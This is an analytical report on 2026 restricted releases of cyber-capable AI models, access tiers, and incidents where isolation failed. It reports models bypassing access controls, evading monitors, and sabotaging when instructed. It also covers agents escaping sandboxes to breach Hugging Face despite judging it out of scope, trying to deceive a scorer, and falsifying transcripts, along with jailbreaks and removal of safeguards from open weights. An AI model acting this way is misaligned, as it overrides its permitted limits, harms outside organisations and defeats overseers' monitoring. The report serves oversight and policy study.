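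GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% rate in OpenAI's test and Astra's 12% rate in the institute's simulation are not comparable measures of restraint, because the tests had different settings and counted different actions as failures. OpenAI's test is a honeypot, in which the testers plant a vulnerable service near the real target and see whether the model attacks it. The institute's simulation provided a whole imitation internet, where a supply-chain attack could involve false identities and long deception of other programmers.

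Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors in the institute's simulation. In OpenAI's honeypot test, however, it never attacked, while the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the runs. Neither result can therefore serve as a general measure of Astra's restraint. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's honeypot result comes from two planted services in unusual conditions.

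GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% result may also partly reflect practice on a similar problem. OpenAI developed the honeypot test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of that incident. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises for Astra to imitate the test or the incident.

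Astra also often considered whether the institute's environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, its attacks there are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the institute points out that other companies' models have called parts of a real environment simulated before acting out of scope. A model that suspects a test might also behave better than usual, which would make the honeypot result too favourable. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort.

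OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than either hacking test, and the results suggest a real but smaller improvement. Some flagged actions would matter for tiers. In one case, Astra wasn't allowed to add users to a test workspace, so it bypassed the access controls and added the users directly to the database.

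#### What stands behind restraint

If the model's restraint fails, OpenAI relies on monitors that read its actions and written reasoning. These monitors have become less reliable because Astra often writes shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence they need, and because it is better at controlling what it writes. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its thoughts 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that calls in security staff. A more sensitive monitor with access to the complete record caught almost every attempt, but it would raise more false alarms in everyday use.

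Astra is also better at getting through the next barrier, isolation. OpenAI gave it 22 pieces of software of the kinds used in the company's isolated systems, and Astra broke into 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI adds further containment around such software, so this doesn't mean Astra could escape from 10 real systems, but that containment would have to stop more attacks.

OpenAI regards the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, as the main protection against unauthorised actions. However, the results of alignment tests depend heavily on the situation.

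### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusals trained into it, and can try to remove those with further training.

Research from 2023 and 2024 showed that removing safeguards from the models of that time was cheap. Toh and Jain review several experiments, including one that removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 in computing costs. Another needed only about a hundred training examples. A third weakened a model's safeguards with harmless data, so a user could do this by accident. Researchers also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own customisation service, but in that case the developer could detect the change and withdraw access.

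Those models are now old, and today's resist jailbreaks far better. But more recent evidence suggests that someone who can change a model's weights can still train away its reluctance. Taylor and colleagues studied deliberate underperformance in 2025 and found that training on one correct example restored both underperforming models to full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of the hard cyber requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from it in 2026, completed 95%. OpenAI had far more data and expertise than most people who download a model, so this doesn't show that they could easily make the same change.

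Developers can try to make safeguards resistant to tampering, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as in Shevlane's example of a language model trained without medical text. A later user then has to teach the model something new, which should take more work than removing a refusal. The approach is more promising for specialised knowledge of pathogens than for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. It also fails if the user can obtain the missing material.

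Toh and Jain argue that a safety rating of the original model does not transfer to altered copies. This is clearly true of a rating that depends on refusals. It is less true of a capability test on a version with the refusals already removed, because OpenAI and other developers can measure what such a version is able to do. However, users can also add skills, combine models or give a copy new tools, and the original test would miss those gains. The relevant capability for an open-weight model is therefore

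c* = the highest capability of any copy that a realistic attacker could afford to make

rather than the c of the version the developer publishes. Nobody can test every possible copy, so c* is always an estimate. Toh and Jain propose checking whether a model's safeguards survive hostile retraining. If they don't, the model would get the narrowest access its tier permits, or go provisionally into the next tier up.

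### How long a restriction keeps its meaning

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still lose control of a capability if someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks and warns against applying that figure to other skills.

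If these lags hold, an open-weight model would match Astra, released on 3 September 2026, between early January and early April 2027. An open-weight model would match GPT-6 Cyber, released to selected customers on 5 November, between early March and early June 2027. GPT-6 Cyber might keep its lead longer, because general open-weight models don't receive the same cyber training. It might also lose its lead sooner through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. OpenAI has reported attempts to distil its models, according to The Indian Express.

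Open models therefore eventually catch up with any particular restricted model, but a restriction that always covers the newest models continues to separate the tiers. If capability doubles every four months, the rate used earlier for illustration, the best closed models would stay twice as capable as the best open ones with a four-month lag and 3.4 times as capable with a seven-month lag. A fixed capability threshold would separate closed models from open ones only until the open ones reached it.

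#### Is a few months enough to patch?

Supporters of restricted release reply that a few months can be very valuable in cybersecurity. Defenders with early access can find and repair the flaws that a later open-weight model would exploit. Their usable head start is

head start = L − a − p

where L is the open-weight lag, a is the time before defenders get access, and p is the time needed to write and install patches. If access takes one month and patching takes two, a four-month lag leaves one month to spare and a seven-month lag leaves four.

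GPT-6 Cyber's early results support this argument. OpenAI used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity and has begun to fix. The Indian Express reports that the model also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same testing system. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 for each exploited flaw, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. That is cheap for a company protecting widely used software, but an attacker with an equally capable open-weight model could eventually run a similar search.

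Reports differ on how much of the repair work is finished. OpenAI has sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and ETV Bharat reports that work on other fixes was still in progress. The Vanguard USA, relying on CyberScoop, reports that all the vulnerabilities had been patched. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Browsers can update themselves within days, but factories and power plants often cannot easily stop their equipment to install patches. In a mock power plant, GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty parts of a grid.

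Defenders also need a model that will help with their work. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. For these researchers, *a* in the formula is the wait until a model will help them, which may be longer than the wait for an account.

The argument for patching is weaker in biology. A software company can send one patch to millions of computers, whereas a new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. Four months' warning of a capability could help governments prepare, but it would rarely be enough to protect a population against an unfamiliar pathogen.

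## Records of restricted releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that could use it to repair software. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release and was trying to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the company's warning that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

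Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to several more models over the following months. The records of these releases show who the companies gave access to, what they checked, and how soon they expanded access. The records are weaker evidence of whether the restrictions prevented misuse, because a prevented attack leaves no trace.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in credits, so cost was probably not a serious barrier for the first members.

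On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of them are rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners.

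Attackers can still use a discovered flaw until it is patched, so the counts of discovered flaws don't measure how much safer the partners' systems became. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It said that open-source developers and the defenders of critical infrastructure were severely short of resources. In the head-start formula, early access reduced the wait for a capable model, but patching time remained a problem. The company responded by offering free scans to open-source projects and placing engineers on site at infrastructure operators.

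It is also hard to tell how many of these flaws an attacker could have found without Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an unnamed security firm's test of a later version. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, one in six had escaped every other leading model the firm tried, and at least one of those models had found each of the rest. Unless the other models are restricted too, keeping Mythos away from attackers protects mainly against the bugs that those models miss.

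### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had applied so far. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The safeguards were all that separated the two tiers, so Anthropic set them cautiously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers blocked harmful requests, ambiguous requests, and a wide "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. This margin applies the idea of a buffer below a capability threshold to individual requests. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

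#### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government barred every foreign national from using either model. Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, reported that the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to impose the ban. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

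The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises other developers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

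A developer can enforce a tier only if it knows the fact that the tier depends on. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos and could use classifiers to assess what Fable users were asking for, but neither showed a user's citizenship. Citizenship is also a poor guide to intent, since the order would have removed access from a foreign engineer at a Glasswing partner but not from an American criminal.

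Ten days earlier, on 2 June, an executive order on advanced AI had set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to handle software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had worked with several agencies while they developed the approach behind the order. The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so at least some officials already knew the model well when the Commerce Department acted.

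#### What the government was worried about

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers' bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that leading developers could hardly release anything if a single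 narrow bypass were grounds for recalling a model.

These comparisons are good evidence about the examples in the Amazon report, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have produced. Anthropic also ran them itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions of the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

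The two sides had no common measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily other people could learn the technique

The Amazon finding would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparisons are right. It might score higher on the last two, because Anthropic described one version of the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal did not set weights for the four points, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

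#### How access returned

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners in the US and abroad. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos had more dangerous abilities available, but it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were, which made them easier to approve than Fable's anonymous public users.

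Anthropic's announcement did not name the approved organisations or explain how the government had chosen them. Glasswing members outside the group therefore could not learn from it what would restore their access.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix for the 18-day standoff as a single safety filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, that model could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, although it has its own safeguards. The filter restored the separation between Fable and Mythos, but if Anthropic was right about the weaker models, it did little to reduce what a determined attacker could do.

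Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Christopher Padilla, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that it showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, a healthcare email company that covers security news. Anthropic, which made a similar complaint, supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants it set out in a law with a transparent process.

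The episode also gave officials a larger role in later releases. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release. It also promised computing power for the tests. OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. This request was less disruptive than the order to Anthropic because customers were not yet relying on the model.

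### From a partner list to an application form

Glasswing was open only to organisations that Anthropic had selected. In August the company began offering others the benefits of Mythos without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can direct a model freely. A customer of Anthropic's Claude Security product chooses code for Mythos to scan in the background. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack.

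This narrows what a dishonest customer can do, though a list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to an attacker. The method therefore depends on customers scanning only their own code. Anthropic describes the product as a tool for scanning "code you own", and a person has to approve every patch.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on its other models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three access tiers, all including Mythos. Security teams can now apply online instead of waiting for an invitation. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December.

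| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks to test defences, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
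| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of experience, such as professional certificates or accreditation | Also proof of authority to test such systems; joint review with the US government |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to invent a customer, but they would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June, because a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship and a company's registration number doesn't show its staff's nationality.

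Security rules are stricter in the higher tiers. Defense members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys every seven days. From 15 December they must also use phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team members must restrict outgoing network connections, use devices that the organisation controls, and carry out background checks. Specialized members must also use single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

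Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through its own software, for example by keeping a group's access inactive until its keys meet the requirement. For others, such as background checks, the applicant attests that the controls are in place. A careless member could therefore complete the form without having the required controls.

#### What each tier unlocks

Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges and five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

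| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

The public and Defense tiers were well separated from Red Team in this test, but Red Team Access removed practically all the blocking that affected the results. Its 68% success rate matches the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports for the same model without safeguards. Red Team members still face some real-time blocks, such as those against deploying ransomware, but the challenges in this test did not trigger them. For most offensive work, Anthropic therefore depends on admitting the right organisations and noticing misuse afterwards.

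The test used ordinary requests, so it did not measure how often a Defense member could get past the blocks by disguising an attack. It does show that a model's name is now a poor guide to its user's tier. In April, only a group of about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. By October, a researcher with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for it, though most offensive work would be blocked.

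#### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into Blue and Red levels in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, published on 11 August, reports that only approved users could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, the first model for the Red level. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

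OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to only some Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding flaws and developing repairs within limits the researcher sets. The company added checks on identity and account security. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak as a whole.

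OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. On launch day, it also opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone at that level. OpenAI thus widened access to the older model as the newer one replaced it, much as it had released GPT-2 in successive sizes in 2019.

### How long the restrictions lasted

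None of these restrictions stayed in its first form for long.

| Model | First users | Next group | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | About 150 more organisations | 8 weeks |
| Mythos 5, June | A few Glasswing partners | Claude Enterprise customers, through security scans only | 10 weeks |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Some approved users | All Daybreak Red customers | About 12 weeks |
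| Mythos 5.2, November | Members of Anthropic's verification programmes | Claude Enterprise customers, through security scans only | None |

Open-weight models trail closed ones by an estimated four to seven months, and the companies widened access sooner than that. For the newest models, the companies' own decisions about whom to admit therefore determined how long access stayed narrow, since open competitors had not yet had time to catch up.

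Although access has widened, an Enterprise customer who runs a scan with Mythos 5.2 gets far less than a Red Team member who can direct the model. Later entrants are getting newer models, though. In October, Anthropic accepted applications for Mythos 5.1, its latest Mythos model at the time, rather than only for Mythos Preview, whose abilities were by then six months old. Prices have also fallen, with Mythos 5.2 starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

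With its new members, the tier has spread far from its original purpose. One is signageOS, whose software manages more than 180,000 connected devices, mostly public screens. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) explains why such a company might need protection: in October 2025, attackers broke into another supplier's system and put a false bomb warning on bus-stop displays in Los Angeles. The case for admitting signageOS is reasonable, but many thousands of companies could make a similar one, and each approval adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

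On 30 November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### Defenders outside the tiers

Some defenders have had to wait, and others cannot get the access they want. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, although Indian companies maintain software used worldwide. Nasscom, the country's software industry association, reportedly made that argument in a letter to Anthropic. The June expansion included India, but Anthropic did not name the recipients. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an email company in Jaipur that announced its admission in November. The company did not disclose its tier or who on its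 staff could use the model, so its customers cannot tell what the approval allows.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives some reasons for turning an applicant down. One is the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible concerns about who would end up using the model, but they mean that an honest security firm may fail to qualify because of its country or its customers.

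Independent researchers can get Defense Access, which lets them confirm a vulnerability, but not Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits. Testing firms can apply for Red Team Access, but in December reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Security researchers have also complained about the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

Public users have probably had the most false alarms. Many complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad even before the June classifier made them stricter. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added nothing to the separation between Fable and Mythos.

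### Whether the access tiers held

The Amazon researchers showed in June that a user could cross the boundary around Fable. An outsider could also reach a restricted model by stealing a member's account, deceiving application reviewers, or persuading an approved user to pass on the results.

The risk from stolen accounts grows with the number of users. Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations moved into Specialized Access. If each of them filled all 25 places, 5,000 people would have accounts in the least restricted tier. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, and that these events are independent. The chance that an outsider gets into at least one account is then

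1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

With the first 50 organisations and the same number of places each, it would be 71%. The 0.1% is an assumption, and some accounts would be easier to break into than others. Even so, a company that admits thousands of users should expect some to lose control of their accounts, however carefully it checks each applicant. Its protection then depends on how soon it notices an intruder and how much damage the intruder can do first.

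Anthropic has tried to limit how widely access spreads within each organisation. On its developer platform, an administrator must assign access to a specific group of users, which cannot be the default group. If a Red Team or Specialized member exceeds its user limit, all its groups lose access until it is back within the limit. Smaller companies on a Team plan can't assign access by group, so Defense Access there extends to every user.

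A member also cannot freely resell what it receives. Its staff may do security work for clients only after a separate approval, and they must review the finished results before clients see them. Clients cannot prompt the model, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that would let them.

Monitoring is the main check on an approved user who turns dishonest. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, except for organisations that already had permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without retention. It cannot search those members' old conversations in the same way for misuse it missed at the time. It plans to address this by automatically monitoring records that stay in the customer's own storage.

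Confirmed cases of unauthorised access give only a minimum count, because an intruder who uses a security firm's account to search for flaws may look like the firm's own staff. A company that monitors well may also report more cases than one that monitors badly. To compare the programmes, outsiders would need to know how many accounts each company checked, how many it suspended, and how long misuse went on before anyone noticed.

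If no harm is linked to a model after a restricted release, the reason is equally hard to determine. The restriction may have stopped attackers, they may have used other models, or they may have done harm that nobody traced to this one. The companies chose their early users for their importance and security, so those users' conduct is also a poor guide to what the public would have done. A better study would compare similar groups that gain access at different times, and count attacks as well as repairs. Anthropic expanded access gradually, which could have supplied such groups, but it chose which organisations went first, and the later ones received newer models with different safeguards.

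## Incident reports of isolation that failed

Before release, developers rely mainly on isolation rather than access tiers. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached real systems outside their test or training environments.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. That model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

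According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran in sandboxes separate from the company's infrastructure and the public internet, and had no approved way to contact one another. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which had limited internet access. The agents exploited flaws in that service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

#### Two months of warnings

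Agents had been misusing this service since the spring. One left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and by 26 May agents had used the service to access the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed both problems in late May. The leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

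On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

By 4 July, the agents' heavy use had crashed the service. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and told the software's maker about the main one. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

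The missed signs in May had a lasting effect because the research model was still in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar ways around the rules. Rebuilding the service in July erased the messages but could not undo what the model had learned.

#### From escape to discovery

On 10 July, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Over the next three days, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers. They obtained more credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, but later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident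 in Plain English*.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned a separate attack by agents on the company's internal systems. By then agents had administrator control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

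This alert would not have sounded if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone. Hugging Face might still have identified the source, because it had found the address of OpenAI's software service during its investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the software service from that research environment and initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from it. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In the following weeks, OpenAI introduced network controls designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

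#### What outside investigators found

OpenAI also let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

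The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

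OpenAI's technical report emphasizes more strongly that agents looked for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The problem was worse on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

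METR found that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may refer to different records. If agents could alter the record a monitor reads, even a good monitor might miss an escape.

OpenAI could redact METR's published report, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although METR describes the agents as often unreliable. The investigators did not examine the incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is probably reliable on the main points, because the company had little reason to invent mistakes of its own.

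### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, states that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

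Anthropic then temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

A model in a misconfigured evaluation can follow its instructions exactly and still attack a real organisation. Training it to respect limits would not help if it could not tell that the target was real. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task, and attacked it anyway.

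Configuration errors can also occur when outside organisations run tests. OpenAI has said that incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face breach. In outside tests, the developer supplies the model and the tester often builds the environment, so each may assume that the other has checked the network settings.

### The training run of 20 September

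Two months after the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent in a training run sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI relied on network controls to isolate the training environment, but a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses left a limited route to the internet.

This time OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent's contact with a public chatbot during training led to a leak.

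OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It then added blocks at two independent layers. Had both layers depended on the same setting, a single mistake could have opened both.

OpenAI has disclosed other cases in which isolation was not the main problem. In one, a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics site and took data, according to 日本時事新聞.

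### What the cases have in common

The times in the table start when agents first got out or took control of the service. The Press Trust of India's September report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, covers OpenAI's disclosure of the last case.

| Case | Cause | Time to detection | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, 26 May | Flaw in a shared software service | Around the same time, by one team | Two to three months |
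| OpenAI's ExploitGym test, 26 June | Another flaw in the same service | One day to the first alert, nine to discover administrator control | Up to two months |
| Hugging Face breach, internet access from 8 July | Further flaws in the rebuilt service | 11 days | 8 days by Hugging Face, 13 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Misconfiguration | Less than four months | Up to four months |
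| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Misconfigured network service | 15 minutes | Within five days |

In all four OpenAI cases, agents got out through a supporting service that the sandbox needed to work. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but had not established that every service the agents could reach was closed too. Establishing this requires someone to try to get out, because a design document or a list of blocked addresses is not enough. Until July, the most persistent attempts seem to have come from the agents themselves.

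The boundary also depended on other organisations and their users, whose security the developer could not control. An outside company had written the software service, and Hugging Face's users had exposed their own credentials. Agents also launched part of the attack from a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open without a password. Modal reported that its platform remained secure.

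OpenAI's monitoring was weakest where it expected the least danger. The company had network alarms in July, but the research model lacked the monitoring that OpenAI has since made compulsory for its most capable training runs. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had classified its own model as less risky than it was, and the separation then failed.

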